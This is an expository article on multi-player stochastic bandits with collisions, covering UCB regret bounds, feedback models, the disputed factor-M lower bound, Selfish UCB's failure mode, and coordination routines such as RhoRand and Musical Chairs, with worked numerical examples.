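# Multi-player stochastic bandits with collisions

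## The model: players, shared arms and collisions

A multi-player stochastic bandit models several learners, called players, who repeatedly choose among the same options, called arms after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each arm gives a random reward between 0 and 1, with a fixed mean that no player knows at the start. When two or more players choose the same arm in the same round, they collide, and in the standard version all of them receive 0. The players want to maximize the group's total reward but cannot communicate directly. The model comes from radio engineering, where the arms are frequency channels and the players are devices that interfere with each other's transmissions. It has since become a subject of its own in learning theory.

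### Learning alone

A single player faces no collisions and only has to learn which arm is best. Suppose there are five arms, numbered 1 to 5, with mean rewards 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. A player who knew the means would choose arm 1 in every round. A player who does not know them has to try the arms to find out, and each try of a poorer arm earns less than arm 1 would, by 0.1 on average for arm 2 and 0.7 for arm 5. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) describes this dilemma in the field's usual terms, as the need to balance exploration (gathering information about the arms) against exploitation (choosing the arm that looks best so far).

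Exploitation alone can leave the player stuck on a worse arm. Suppose every arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the player tries each arm once, then always picks the one with the best average. With probability 1/10, arm 1 gives 0 on its only trial. If any other arm gave 1, that arm's average stays above 0, so the player never returns to arm 1 and the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. This loss, called regret, is the expected total reward over T rounds of a player who knows the means, minus that of the actual player.

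The usual remedy is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace the idea to a 1985 paper by Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins. In its common form the player tries every arm once, and after that always chooses the arm with the highest index

$$\hat\mu_k(t) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N_k(t)}},$$

where $\hat\mu_k(t)$ is the average reward that arm $k$ has paid so far, $N_k(t)$ is the number of times the player has chosen it, and $t$ is the current round. The first term rewards exploitation. The second is a bonus for ignorance, large for arms the player has rarely tried.

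For example, suppose that by round 1,000 the player has chosen arm 1 in 800 rounds and arm 4 in only 20, and that both averages equal the true means. Arm 1 has index 0.9 + 0.13 = 1.03 and arm 4 has index 0.4 + 0.83 = 1.23, so the player goes back to arm 4. After about 15 more tries, arm 4's bonus has shrunk to 0.63 and its index has dropped below arm 1's, so the player stops choosing it for a long time.

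Sébastien Bubeck's lecture notes, *bandit theory part i* (2016), bound the loss from this strategy over T rounds with a short argument, which is easiest with log T in place of log t under the root. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, the true mean of every relevant arm lies within one bonus of its average at all times. Let Δ be the gap between the best arm's mean and the mean of some worse arm. Once the player has chosen the worse arm 8 log T / Δ² times, its bonus is at most Δ/2. Its average exceeds its mean by at most one bonus, and the index adds another, so the index is at most the arm's mean plus Δ, which is the best arm's mean. The best arm's index stays above that level, so the player stops choosing the worse arm. Each choice of the worse arm loses Δ, so the total loss on it is about 8 log T / Δ. For T = 10,000, this allows about 295 choices of arm 4 and a total loss of about 1,360 over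 all four worse arms, compared with the 9,000 that arm 1 would yield.

A player who drops the best arm by mistake could lose reward in every remaining round, so the chance of that mistake has to be around 1/T. This chance falls exponentially with the number of samples, so about log T samples are enough, which is why regret grows logarithmically. Lai and Robbins also proved that no rule that does reasonably well on every set of means can make regret grow more slowly than log T.

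The bound 8 log T / Δ becomes very large when Δ is tiny, but the loss can never exceed ΔT, which is what a player would lose by choosing the poorer arm in every round. The worst case is where the two bounds meet. With two arms and T = 10,000, they meet at Δ ≈ 0.086, where each is about 860; in general they meet at a loss of order √(T log T). A better rule can remove the logarithm but not the √T. Telling apart two arms whose means differ by 1/√T takes about T samples, so the player is close to guessing for the whole game and loses 1/√T in a fixed share of the rounds, for a total of order √T. This is why researchers state results in two forms, one growing like log T with a constant that depends on the means, and one growing like √T that holds whatever the means are.

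### Radios in search of a free channel

Regulators license many radio bands to paying customers, the primary users, who leave them idle much of the time. In the 2000s engineers proposed letting other devices, the secondary users, transmit whenever a band was free. Such a device can listen to only one channel at a time, and it does not know which channels are usually empty. This is a bandit problem in which the channels are the arms and an arm's mean is the share of time slots in which its primary user is silent. Wassim Jouini and colleagues applied UCB to a single such radio in 2009 and 2010.

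A secondary user is unlikely to be alone, and two users who pick the same free channel ruin both transmissions. Two groups formulated this as the multi-player problem at nearly the same time. Liu and Zhao (2009) did so in *Distributed Learning in Multi-Armed Bandit with Multiple Players*, published in a journal in 2010. Anandkumar, Michael and colleagues (2010) presented a first version in 2010 and published the full work in a journal in 2011 as *Distributed Algorithms for Learning and Cognitive Medium Access with Logarithmic Regret*. Both groups proved that players can keep the group's regret to logarithmic growth without exchanging messages. Liu and Zhao also suggested other uses, including agents choosing sites for mining ore and rival products choosing websites for their advertisements. Radio has remained the main motivation, and researchers have since tried bandit rules on real devices.

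### Several players on the same arms

There are M players and K arms, with M no larger than K. In each round t every player m chooses an arm, all at the same moment, and each relies only on its own past observations. If player m chooses arm k, it receives

$$r^m(t) = X_k(t)\,\bigl(1-\eta_k(t)\bigr).$$

Here $X_k(t)$ is arm k's underlying reward in round t, a random draw with mean $\mu_k$. The collision indicator $\eta_k(t)$ equals 1 if two or more players chose arm k and 0 otherwise. A lone player receives the underlying reward, and colliding players receive 0. Liu and Zhao also analysed a milder rule under which colliding players split the reward, but the zero-reward rule became standard.

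M cooperating players do best when they occupy the M arms with the highest means, one player to each. These are the top-M arms. Collective regret compares the players' earnings with that ideal:

$$R(T) = T\,\bigl(\mu_{(1)}+\dots+\mu_{(M)}\bigr) \;-\; \sum_{m\le M}\,\sum_{t\le T}\mathbb{E}\bigl[r^m(t)\bigr],$$

where $\mu_{(k)}$ is the k-th highest mean. The condition M ≤ K ensures that an assignment without collisions exists. If M equals K there is little left to learn, since the players have to fill every arm anyway.

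With three players on the five arms above, the top-3 arms are arms 1, 2 and 3, and the ideal total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 per round, or 0.8 for each player if they take turns on the three arms. A round in which two players choose arm 1 and the third chooses arm 3 brings in 0.7 in expectation and adds 1.7 to the regret. The gap, meaning the difference between the worst top-M arm and the best arm outside the top M, is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. For a lone player on the same arms, the gap is only 0.1, between arms 1 and 2. In this respect three players have the easier learning task. They need to find the three best arms, but the order among those three does not affect the total.

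The hard part is spreading the players across different arms. Suppose the players don't learn, and each picks one of the five arms uniformly at random in every round. A given player avoids a collision only if both others pick other arms, which has probability (4/5)² = 0.64. The five means average 0.6, so each player earns an average of 0.64 × 0.6 = 0.384 per round. Together the three earn 1.152, or 48% of the ideal. The regret is 1.248 per round, or 12,480 after 10,000 rounds.

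A controller who sent the three players to three different arms, still at random, would collect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 per round, so ignorance of the means accounts for 0.6 of the loss and collisions for the other 0.648. A better controller would also learn from all the players' rewards. The centralised benchmark is the regret of a controller who chooses an arm for each of the M players and sees all their rewards. Researchers compare the regret of players without a controller to this benchmark.

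### What a player sees after each round

A player who receives 0 may not know whether the arm's own reward was 0 or another player chose the same arm. The literature distinguishes four cases, according to what the player can observe. The table describes them for rewards that are either 0 or 1.

| Feedback | The player sees | What it can conclude from a received 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full sensing | the collision indicator and the underlying reward | whether it collided, and what the arm would have paid |
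| Statistic sensing | the underlying reward and the received reward | a collision if the underlying reward was 1; no conclusion about collisions if it was 0 |
| Collision sensing | the collision indicator and the received reward | if it did not collide, the arm paid 0; if it did, the underlying reward stays hidden |
| No sensing | the received reward only | nothing certain |

Statistic sensing fits the secondary users described above. The device first listens for the licensed user, which gives it the underlying reward. If the channel is free, the device transmits and waits for an acknowledgement, and a missing acknowledgement means that another secondary user was transmitting too. If the licensed user is active, the device stays silent and doesn't learn whether another secondary user chose that channel. With full sensing, it would learn this every time it chose a channel, whether or not the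 licensed user was active. Besson and Kaufmann (2017), in *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited*, noted that nobody had studied full sensing before them.

Collision sensing would suit a device that cannot listen before it transmits, but whose base station can tell overlapping signals from silence and reports the collision. *Distributed Learning in Ad-Hoc Networks* (2020) states that a colliding player does not learn which players it collided with or how many there were.

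The no-sensing setting applies to cheap devices in the Internet of Things, such as battery-powered meters on the long-range radio standard LoRaWAN. They transmit without listening first and either get an acknowledgement or do not. Gan (2026) notes in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* that a device whose transmission fails cannot tell a bad channel from an occupied one. In the example with three players choosing at random, a player who gets 0 on arm 1 has collided with probability 0.36/0.424, about 85%. On arm 5 the probability is 0.36/0.872, about 41%. The player cannot calculate either probability because that requires the means it is trying to learn.

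A reward of 0 is ambiguous only if an arm can give exactly 0 without a collision. Besson and Kaufmann point out that if the underlying reward varies continuously and never equals 0, a received 0 always reveals a collision. They therefore regard rewards of 0 or 1 as the hardest case.

In the homogeneous setting, to which the five-arm example belongs, each arm has the same mean for all players. In the heterogeneous setting, the means differ between players. Kalathil, Nayyar and Jain (2012), in *Decentralized Learning for Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits*, motivate this setting with wireless channels whose quality varies between users. Distance from the receiver and obstacles on the way are enough to cause this variation. There are then M × K unknown means instead of K, and the ideal is the one-to-one assignment of players to arms with the highest sum of means, rather than a list of the best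 arms. Some players may not get the arm with their own highest mean in that assignment.

### What the players have in common from the start

Players in this model cannot talk, but most algorithms rely on a good deal of prior agreement. Four assumptions usually pass without comment.

- A common clock. All players choose at the same instants, so that round 57 is the same moment for everyone and they can take turns. Arroues-Paykin, Boursier and Perchet (2026), in *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, consider this unrepresentative of many real networks, where devices are active only part of the time. In one European band for such devices, at 868 MHz, the rules let each device transmit at most 1% of the time.
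- A common numbering of the arms. Everyone means the same thing by "arm 4". For radio channels this is harmless, since the frequency itself can serve as the label.
- A known horizon. The players know T in advance and use it to decide how sure they must be before they give up on an arm. Boursier and Perchet consider this a minor matter, because there are standard ways to adapt an algorithm to an unknown T.
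- A common start and end. Everyone joins in round 1 and stays until round T. *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025) drops this assumption and lets players come and go at times that they do not know themselves.

Algorithms often require additional assumptions. Some need the players to know M, and some need each player to start with a rank, a distinct number from 1 to M. The fixed means are also an idealisation. Anandkumar and colleagues acknowledge that a licensed user's traffic in one slot usually depends on the slot before, but argue that independent draws are a fair approximation when the slots are long or the traffic comes in bursts. Their guarantees, like most in the field, hold under what they call self play, where every player follows the same rule.

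## What collisions cost, and why independent learning fails

Three players who choose at random lose 1.248 per round on the five-arm example, 0.648 of which comes from collisions. Besson and Kaufmann showed that the regret of any rule can be split in a similar way. Let $N_{(k)}$ be the number of times the players together choose the k-th best arm over T rounds. Let $C_{(k)}$ be the number of those choices that end in a collision, so two players who collide once add 2 to $C_{(k)}$.

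Each choice of an arm earns the arm's mean, except for colliding choices, which earn nothing. The players' expected earnings are therefore the sum of $\mu_{(k)}(\mathbb{E}[N_{(k)}]-\mathbb{E}[C_{(k)}])$ over all arms. M players make MT choices in all, so the quantity $\mu_{(M)}\bigl(\sum_k N_{(k)} - MT\bigr)$ equals 0, and adding it to the regret changes nothing. Sorting the terms then gives

$$R(T)=\underbrace{\sum_{k>M}(\mu_{(M)}-\mu_{(k)})\,\mathbb{E}[N_{(k)}]}_{\text{choices outside the top }M}+\underbrace{\sum_{k\le M}(\mu_{(k)}-\mu_{(M)})\,(T-\mathbb{E}[N_{(k)}])}_{\text{too few choices of the best arms}}+\underbrace{\sum_{k}\mu_{(k)}\,\mathbb{E}[C_{(k)}]}_{\text{collisions}}.$$

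In the example, choosing arm 4 loses 0.3 and choosing arm 5 loses 0.5, because their means are that much lower than arm 3's. A round loses 0.2 if nobody uses arm 1 and 0.1 if nobody uses arm 2. In a collision, every player involved loses the arm's full mean. For the three random players, these three losses total 0.48, 0.12 and 0.648 per round.

The middle sum can be negative, because several players can choose the same arm in one round. If all three choose arm 1, the middle sum is 0.2 × (1 − 3) + 0.1 = −0.3 and the collision sum is 2.7. The total is 2.4, the whole ideal reward. The collision sum always more than offsets a negative middle sum, because a top-M arm chosen by n ≥ 2 players adds $\mu_{(k)}+(n-1)\mu_{(M)}$ to the two sums combined, which is positive. The regret is therefore at least the loss from choices outside the top M.

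A top-M arm is empty only if some player chooses an arm outside the top M or two or more players choose the same arm. A rule that makes both mistakes rare also keeps the middle sum small, so proofs of low regret usually count only these two mistakes.

A collision loses the group more reward than trying a worse arm does. If the players occupy arms 1, 2 and 3 and the one on arm 3 tries arm 4 for a round, the group loses 0.3. If the player on arm 2 instead tries arm 1 and collides with the player there, the group loses 1.7.

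### What even a controller must lose

A controller who assigns the players to arms has no collisions, but still has to find out which arms are the best. Venkatachalam Anantharam, Pravin Varaiya and Jean Walrand worked out the price of this in 1987, long before anyone studied the multi-player problem. Their bound covers every rule that does reasonably well everywhere, meaning that on every set of means its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Without this condition the question would be empty, because a rule that always plays arms 1, 2 and 3 has no regret on the example and a terrible one on other sets of means. Let $d_k$ be the amount by which the mean of the k-th best arm falls short of the mean of the M-th best. For rewards of 0 or 1, the regret is then at least, to leading order in T,

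$$\log T\;\times\sum_{k=M+1}^{K}\frac{d_k}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_{(k)},\mu_{(M)})},\qquad\text{where}\quad \mathrm{kl}(p,q)=(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}+p\log\frac pq.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence kl(p, q) measures how much evidence one draw from an arm with mean p gives, on average, against the hypothesis that its mean is q. Arm 4 has mean 0.4, and the controller can neglect it only after ruling out that it is as good as arm 3, which has mean 0.7. Each draw of arm 4 gives kl(0.4, 0.7) = 0.192 of evidence on average. The controller needs about log T of evidence in total, because the chance of a permanent mistake must be around 1/T. That takes log T / 0.192 draws, or 60 when T = 100,000. Arm 5 takes only 22 draws, because kl(0.2, 0.7) = 0.534.

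Each of the 60 draws of arm 4 reduces expected reward by 0.3, and each of the 22 draws of arm 5 reduces it by 0.5. The bound is 1.56 log T + 0.94 log T = 2.50 log T, or about 29 units of reward at T = 100,000. Three players who all collide in every round lose that much in 12 rounds. The bound holds in the limit of large T, so 29 is a guide and not a guaranteed minimum.

The order of the arguments in kl matters because the evidence comes from the worse arm. Boursier and Perchet reverse them in their survey. The error is small on the running example (2.49 instead of 2.50), but for a top-M arm with mean 0.99 and a worse arm with mean 0.5, the two orders give values that differ by a factor of 2.5.

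With M = 1 the formula gives the single-player bound, which is 4.73 log T on the same five arms, or about 54 units. Three players have an easier learning task, and their controller can keep its regret to roughly half of that.

The bound also holds for players without a controller, because a controller could imitate anything they do. Researchers took almost a decade to settle whether such players can match the best controller.

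### The disputed factor M

It seemed natural that players would have to lose more without a controller. A controller needs 60 draws of arm 4 in total, whichever players make them. If the players can't share what they see, each apparently needs 60 draws of its own, which triples the loss. Liu and Zhao proved a lower bound of this kind in 2010, and Besson and Kaufmann later raised it to M times the centralised bound. On the running example that would be 7.5 log T, or about 86 units at T = 100,000 instead of 29.

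Both proofs were wrong. *SIC-MMAB* (Boursier and Perchet, 2018) gave an algorithm that met the conditions of both theorems, yet its leading regret term matched the centralised bound up to a constant factor. Its players collide on purpose to send each other their results, so they can pool their 60 draws. Later algorithms removed the constant factor.

The proofs wrongly assumed that a collision only loses reward. Liu and Zhao had argued "by considering the best case that they do not collide". But avoiding collisions is not always best, because a collision can also carry information, and over 100,000 rounds that information can be worth far more than the one or two units of reward lost.

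Besson and Kaufmann made a subtler mistake. Their proof compares two worlds in which one arm has different means, and measures how much a player's observations tell it about which world it is in. The proof set the contribution of collisions to zero, which would be correct if the other players behaved the same way in both worlds. But the other players are learning too, so the arms they choose depend on the rewards they have received, and a player who collides with them learns something about the arms.

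Besson and Kaufmann published an erratum in 2019. The factor M still applies, and is exact, for players who do not use the information in their collisions, such as those whose rule almost never lets them collide. Boursier and Perchet (2020), in *Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits*, describe such a rule. Once the players know M and have distinct ranks, its regret is M times the centralised bound plus terms that grow more slowly than log T.

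Neither bound counts the loss from collisions, which in practice is often the larger part of the regret. Besson and Kaufmann found that choosing poor arms was not the dominant term in the regret, in either their guarantees or their simulations. If two players collide on arm 1 in just 1% of 100,000 rounds while the third player is on arm 3, the players lose 1,700 units, nearly 60 times what a controller must lose in order to learn.

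### Three players who ignore each other

The simplest strategy is for each player to ignore the others and run UCB on the rewards it receives, recording a collision as an ordinary 0. Rémi Bonnefoi and colleagues tried this in simulated networks of Internet of Things devices in 2017, and Besson and Kaufmann named it Selfish. The name refers to a rule that all players follow, not to a player who breaks a common rule for its own gain. Selfish doesn't require collision sensing, ranks or knowledge of M.

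If a player collides in half of its visits to arm 1, its average reward there tends towards 0.45 instead of 0.9, and arm 3 starts to look better. Collisions therefore push players away from crowded arms without any coordination.

If one player has settled on arm 1 and another on arm 2, the five arms give the third player mean rewards of 0, 0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The third player in effect faces a single-player bandit problem whose best arm is arm 3, and it will find that arm. The three players then occupy the same arms a controller would have chosen. In Besson and Kaufmann's simulations with six players and nine arms whose means range from 0.1 to 0.9, Selfish clearly beat an established algorithm by Anandkumar and colleagues that uses both sensing and M.

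But UCB's guarantee assumes that an arm's rewards are independent draws with a fixed mean. Here the rewards depend on what the other players are learning at the same time, so the guarantee does not apply, and learning can fail badly.

UCB is deterministic except when arms tie for the highest index, in which case the player picks one of them at random. A player's indices depend only on its record, meaning how often it has chosen each arm and the total reward it has received from each. If two of the three players have the same record in the same round and no arms tie, they choose the same arm and collide. Both receive 0 and update their records identically, so they collide again in the next round unless arms tie.

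As the zeros accumulate, that arm's index falls below another's, and both players move to the other arm in the same round. The third player can't separate them, because they already receive 0 and a collision with it changes neither player's record. The third player can earn at most 0.9 per round, so the group loses at least 1.5 per round while this lasts.

The two-player, two-arm case shows how easily this can start. Let the means be 0.9 and 0.1.

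1. In round 1 the players happen to choose different arms, which has probability 1/2.
2. In round 2 each tries the arm it has not tried yet, so they swap and again avoid a collision.
3. If arm 1 paid 1 both times and arm 2 paid 0 both times, the two records are now the same: one success in one try on arm 1, none in one try on arm 2.
4. In rounds 3 and 4 both choose arm 1, in round 5 both choose arm 2, in round 6 arm 1 and in round 7 arm 2. They collide every time.

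This happens with probability 0.9² × 0.9² / 2 = 0.328. The reverse case, in which arm 2 gives a reward twice and arm 1 doesn't, adds almost nothing. Besson and Kaufmann obtained the same formula by using a computer to enumerate every possible course of the first few rounds. They print 0.328 beside a three-arm problem with means 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but the formula is for two arms and gives that value for means of 0.1 and 0.9. In 1,000 simulated runs of the UCB version, they counted 325 failures.

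The coincidence is rarer with five arms. When rewards are 0 or 1, some arms must be tied after one pull of each, and breaking ties at random gives the players a chance to separate. To keep choosing the same arms forever, the players need identical records in which every arm has a different total reward. This fits Besson and Kaufmann's conjecture that failure becomes less likely as players and arms are added, and their simulations with 9 and 17 arms, in which Selfish did well.

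Most of their simulations used kl-UCB, a refinement of UCB. Its index is the largest value q that the data do not yet rule out, meaning that the number of tries times kl(average, q) is at most log t. In simulations with this index, three arms of means 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and 5,000 rounds, Selfish had a regret of at least 5,000 in 17 of 1,000 runs with two players and in 11 of 1,000 with three. With two players, the three other algorithms they tested had a regret below 100 in every run.

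Averaging over runs can hide such failures. The 17 bad runs raise the mean regret by at least 85, which doesn't look alarming on a plot, but their contribution grows in proportion to T, while the regret of the good runs grows like log T. Besson and Kaufmann therefore plotted the distribution of the regret as well as its mean.

### The proof that the players never part

Besson and Kaufmann could not prove that two players in step stay that way forever, although they did so in every case they computed. The only escape is a tie between two arms, and Boursier and Perchet showed in an appendix to the *SIC-MMAB* paper that no tie ever comes. While two players collide, their totals stay frozen and only the counts grow. Suppose that two arms have paid different totals s and s′ over a and b tries, and that their indices are equal in round t:

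$$\frac{s}{a}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{a}}=\frac{s'}{b}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{b}}.$$

If a = b, this forces s = s′, which contradicts the assumption. If a and b differ, moving the roots to one side shows that their difference is a rational number. Squaring it gives $\log t\,(a+b-2\sqrt{ab})=p$ for some rational p. Isolating the remaining root and squaring again gives

$$(a-b)^2(\log t)^2-2p(a+b)\log t+p^2=0.$$

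This is a quadratic equation in log t with rational coefficients and a nonzero leading coefficient. Because log t is transcendental for every whole number t ≥ 2, it cannot satisfy such an equation, so the tie is impossible.

With some probability that does not depend on T, two players reach matching records in which every arm has a different total. From then on they earn nothing, so expected regret grows in proportion to T.

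The proof assumes exact arithmetic. A computer rounds its numbers, so two indices that differ only in the thirtieth decimal place can become equal, and players on real devices could reach a tie and get unstuck. Boursier and Perchet acknowledge this, and their survey still lists linear regret on finite-precision machines as unproved. However, simulated players got stuck on ordinary computers, which suggests the result holds in practice. The proof also requires rewards of 0 or 1 and the UCB index above. For kl-UCB, the evidence comes from simulations.

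### A little noise

If perfect symmetry is the problem, a small random disturbance might fix it. Besson and Kaufmann considered letting a player act at random after, say, ten collisions in a row, but they thought such tricks hard to tune and analyse. Trinh and Combes (2021), in *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits*, found a simpler change. Each player adds $Z/t$ to the kl-UCB index of every arm in round t, where Z is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution. The noise is private to the player, and its size is typically about 0.01 in round 100 and 0.0001 in round 10,000.

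Such small noise can separate two synchronized players because each player's arm indices stay almost equal. Each player always chooses the arm with the highest index, and the collision then lowers that index. A tiny difference in the indices is enough to send the players to different arms, and after that their histories differ.

Trinh and Combes first compared plain and randomised Selfish kl-UCB on two arms with means 0.9 and 0.1, using two players, 10,000 rounds and 500 runs. The plain version had linear regret in almost 200 runs. The coincidence in the first two rounds would alone account for about 164 of these, and longer coincidences presumably account for the rest. The randomised version's regret never exceeded 1,000.

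Trinh and Combes then ran larger tests over two million rounds, with 2 to 10 players, 3 to 15 arms, and evenly spaced means. They compared Randomised Selfish with algorithms for the no-sensing setting, and gave those algorithms the exact values of the unknown quantities they required, such as the lowest mean. Randomised Selfish had much lower regret in almost every test. With 5 players on 10 arms and means between 0.1 and 0.2, its regret was 200 times smaller than that of EC-SIC, the strongest earlier algorithm. It often beat SIC-MMAB too, even though SIC-MMAB observes collisions.

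Part of the randomised rule's advantage comes from the large constants in competing algorithms. In one three-arm test, a competitor's first exploration phase would have lasted more than 20 million rounds, ten times as long as the simulation. The randomised rule lost when all ten arms had mean 0.5, because there was nothing to learn and the players only needed to avoid collisions. It won when the means varied between 0.49 and 0.51.

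Trinh and Combes prove that the noise is small enough for a lone player to choose each worse arm only as often as the lower bound requires, to leading order. The same holds for a player whose rivals all stay on fixed arms, since those arms give it a reward of 0. The paper has no regret bound for several players learning at once, but conjectures that the regret is logarithmic.

Their simulations support the conjecture but are weak evidence against rare failures. Many of the larger tests averaged results over about 50 runs. Plain Selfish failed in 17 of 1,000 runs on Besson and Kaufmann's three-arm problem with two players. At that rate, 50 runs would include no failures about 42% of the time.

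## How identical players end up on different arms

Selfish fails for a general reason. Players who follow the same rule, draw no random numbers and have observed the same things choose the same arm, so they collide in every round unless something makes them behave differently. Learning about the arms doesn't help, because they all learn the same things. In the running example, three such players lose the full 2.4 per round.

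Players can choose different arms if they have distinct ranks from the start. Player j can aim for the j-th best arm, or the players can take turns on the top arms in a fixed order, as Liu and Zhao proposed. But someone has to assign the ranks, and nobody does this for radios that have different owners and happen to be in range of one another. Without ranks, players can use private random numbers. Trinh and Combes added these to the indices as small noise, but most algorithms use them more directly and let players draw arms at random until they are on different arms.

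Suppose the three players know the means, and each draws one of the top-3 arms at random in every round. They land on three different arms with probability 2/9 and together earn 1.07 per round on average. They would earn 1.152 by drawing from all five arms, because they would collide less often. The players need to stop drawing once they are on different arms, but nobody tells them when that happens.

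### Drawing again after a collision

Anandkumar and colleagues proposed a rule, which later papers call RhoRand, in which a player draws a new random rank only when it has just collided. The rule assumes that every player knows the number of players, M, and senses the underlying reward of the arm it chooses.

1. In each round, the player computes a UCB index for every arm from the underlying rewards it has sensed. Collisions therefore don't distort its averages.
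2. It holds a number from 1 to M, at first 1, and chooses the arm with that place in its own ordering. A player with the number 2 chooses the arm with the second-highest index.
3. If it collides, it draws a new number from 1 to M at random. Otherwise it keeps the number it has.

Once the numbers all differ and the players agree on the order of the top arms, nobody collides and nobody draws again.

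With known means, the players separate quickly on the running example. All three start with the number 1, so they collide on arm 1 in the first round and lose 2.4 units of reward. When all three collide, their new draws are all different in 6 of 27 cases. When two collide and the third is alone, the two must draw the two other arms, which happens in 2 of 9 cases. The chance of separating is 2/9 either way, so the players go through another 3.5 colliding rounds on average and lose another 6.0 units, or 8.4 in all.

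The rule scales badly, however. Anandkumar and colleagues bound the expected number of collisions with known means by

$$M\left[\binom{2M-1}{M}-1\right],$$

which is 27 for three players and 923,770 for ten. The bound is crude, but it reflects a real weakness. Suppose that eight of ten players are alone on their arms and the other two collide. The two draw again, and the chance that they land on the two free arms is 2%. With probability 96%, at least one of them lands on the arm of a player who was alone, and that player must then draw again too.

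The players also have to learn the means well enough to identify the top M arms and put them in the right order. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which some player has this order wrong grows only like log T. Each such mistake can start a new spell of collisions, but the average length of a spell is bounded, so collisions and regret also grow like log T. On the running example, their bound on the number of rounds with a wrong order is about 6,100 log T, or 70,000 of the first 100,000 rounds. The two gaps of 0.1, between arms 1 and 2 and between arms 2 and 3, account for 78% of that bound, although the order of these three arms does not affect the ideal total.

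If M is unknown, a player can start with a guess of m = 1. It draws only numbers from 1 to m and counts its collisions on the m arms it currently ranks highest. When the count passes a threshold, the player raises its guess by one and restarts the count. One collision is enough to abandon the guess of 1. For higher guesses the threshold must grow faster than log T, because even with the right guess the players collide about log T times while they learn. The player never lowers its guess, so a guess that is too high would send it to poor arms for the rest of the game. The regret of this version grows slightly faster than log T.

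### Musical Chairs

In RhoRand, a player who has found an arm of its own can lose it to a newcomer. *Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) fixed this with a routine called Musical Chairs. Each player draws an arm at random from the same set of M arms every round until it has a round without a collision. It then stays on that arm even if another player collides with it later, and only the other player draws again. A player who cannot detect collisions can instead settle on the first arm that gives it a nonzero reward, as in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (2021).

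Suppose that u players have no seat yet. The other M − u players occupy one arm each, so u arms are free. A given player without a seat gets one if it draws a free arm, which has probability u/M, and the u − 1 others who are still drawing all miss that arm. The probability is therefore

$$q(u)=\frac{u}{M}\left(1-\frac1M\right)^{u-1}\;\ge\;\frac1M\left(1-\frac1M\right)^{M-1}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{eM}.$$

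The first inequality holds because u lies between 1 and M. The second holds because $(1-1/M)^{M-1}$ equals $1/(1+\tfrac{1}{M-1})^{M-1}$, and $(1+1/n)^n$ is below e for every n.

A simpler argument improves the bound from 1/(eM) to 1/M. The other M − 1 players can cover at most M − 1 of the M arms, so in every round at least one arm has no other player on it. The player draws such an arm with probability at least 1/M. For three players, the exact values are q(3) = q(2) = 4/9 and q(1) = 1/3, so a player without a seat gets one with probability at least 1/3 in each round, compared with 0.12 under the bound 1/(eM), and waits at most three rounds on average.

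In the running example, the three players all have seats after 3.75 rounds on average and lose 4.6 units in the process. With RhoRand they lose 8.4 units, or would lose 6.0 if they also started with a random draw. Rosenski and colleagues bound this loss by 2e²M², which is 133 units here. The bound is much larger partly because it also covers players who arrive late and choose at random.

*Multi-Agent Lipschitz Bandits* (Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues, 2026) shows that M players can all get seats in a time proportional to M. A rougher estimate gives about M log M rounds, since each player may wait M rounds on average and the group has to wait for the last one. With u players still drawing, the expected number who get a seat in a round is u·q(u), which is at least u²/(eM). Going from u to u − 1 players therefore takes at most about eM/u² rounds. This time is long only for the last few players,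 and the total is less than 4.5M.

### Counting the other players

Musical Chairs requires a set of exactly M arms, so the players have to know M. They can work it out from how often they collide. When every player draws from all K arms at random, a given player avoids a collision with probability $(1-1/K)^{M-1}$. Its collision rate p is 1 minus that, and solving for M gives

$$M = 1+\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-1/K)}.$$

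In the running example, p = 0.36 gives 1 + log 0.64 / log 0.8 = 3. Since M is a whole number, the player can round the result, so any observed rate between 0.285 and 0.428 gives 3. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its mean, 580 rounds are enough for the rate to fall in that range with probability 99%.

The player generally needs more rounds as K grows, because with many arms one extra player changes the collision rate by only about 1/K. Rosenski and colleagues show that a number of rounds proportional to K² is enough. Their formula, which must hold for every M, gives 6,600 rounds for five arms and the same 99%.

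### From seats to ranks

Players can also use seats to get the ranks they lack at the start. To do this, they draw from all K arms instead of the best M, so they don't need to know anything about the arms beforehand. With three players and five arms, each player without a seat gets one with probability at least 0.6 per round, so the chance that anyone is still without a seat after 14 rounds is below 1 in 100,000.

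No two players have the same seat. If every player now moves up one arm per round, returning to arm 1 after arm K, they visit all the arms without colliding. In the running example, this exploration adds 0.6 to the regret per round, compared with 1.248 for drawing arms at random.

The seat numbers can have gaps, though. Three players might sit on arms 2, 3 and 5, while their ranks should be 1, 2 and 3. Boursier and Perchet's SIC-MMAB algorithm starts by converting seat numbers to ranks, which takes 2K rounds. The player on arm k stays there for 2k rounds and then moves up one arm per round. Players with lower seat numbers start moving first, so each one collides exactly once with every higher-numbered player, while that player is still waiting.

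If three players start on arms 2, 3 and 5, the player from arm 2 collides with the player on arm 3 in round 5 and the player on arm 5 in round 7. The player from arm 3 collides with the player on arm 5 in round 8. Each player's rank is 1 plus the number of collisions it had while waiting. The player from arm 3 had one collision while waiting, so its rank is 2. It had two collisions in total, so it knows that there are three players. The procedure takes ten rounds and three collisions, far fewer than estimating M from a collision rate would take.

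### Explore first, then sit down

Rosenski and colleagues built a complete algorithm from random exploration and Musical Chairs. It needs collision sensing, and runs as follows.

1. For the first $T_0$ rounds, every player draws from all K arms at random. It records the reward when it does not collide and counts its collisions.
2. It sorts the arms by average reward and calculates M from its collision rate.
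3. It plays Musical Chairs on its own top M arms and stays on its seat until round T.

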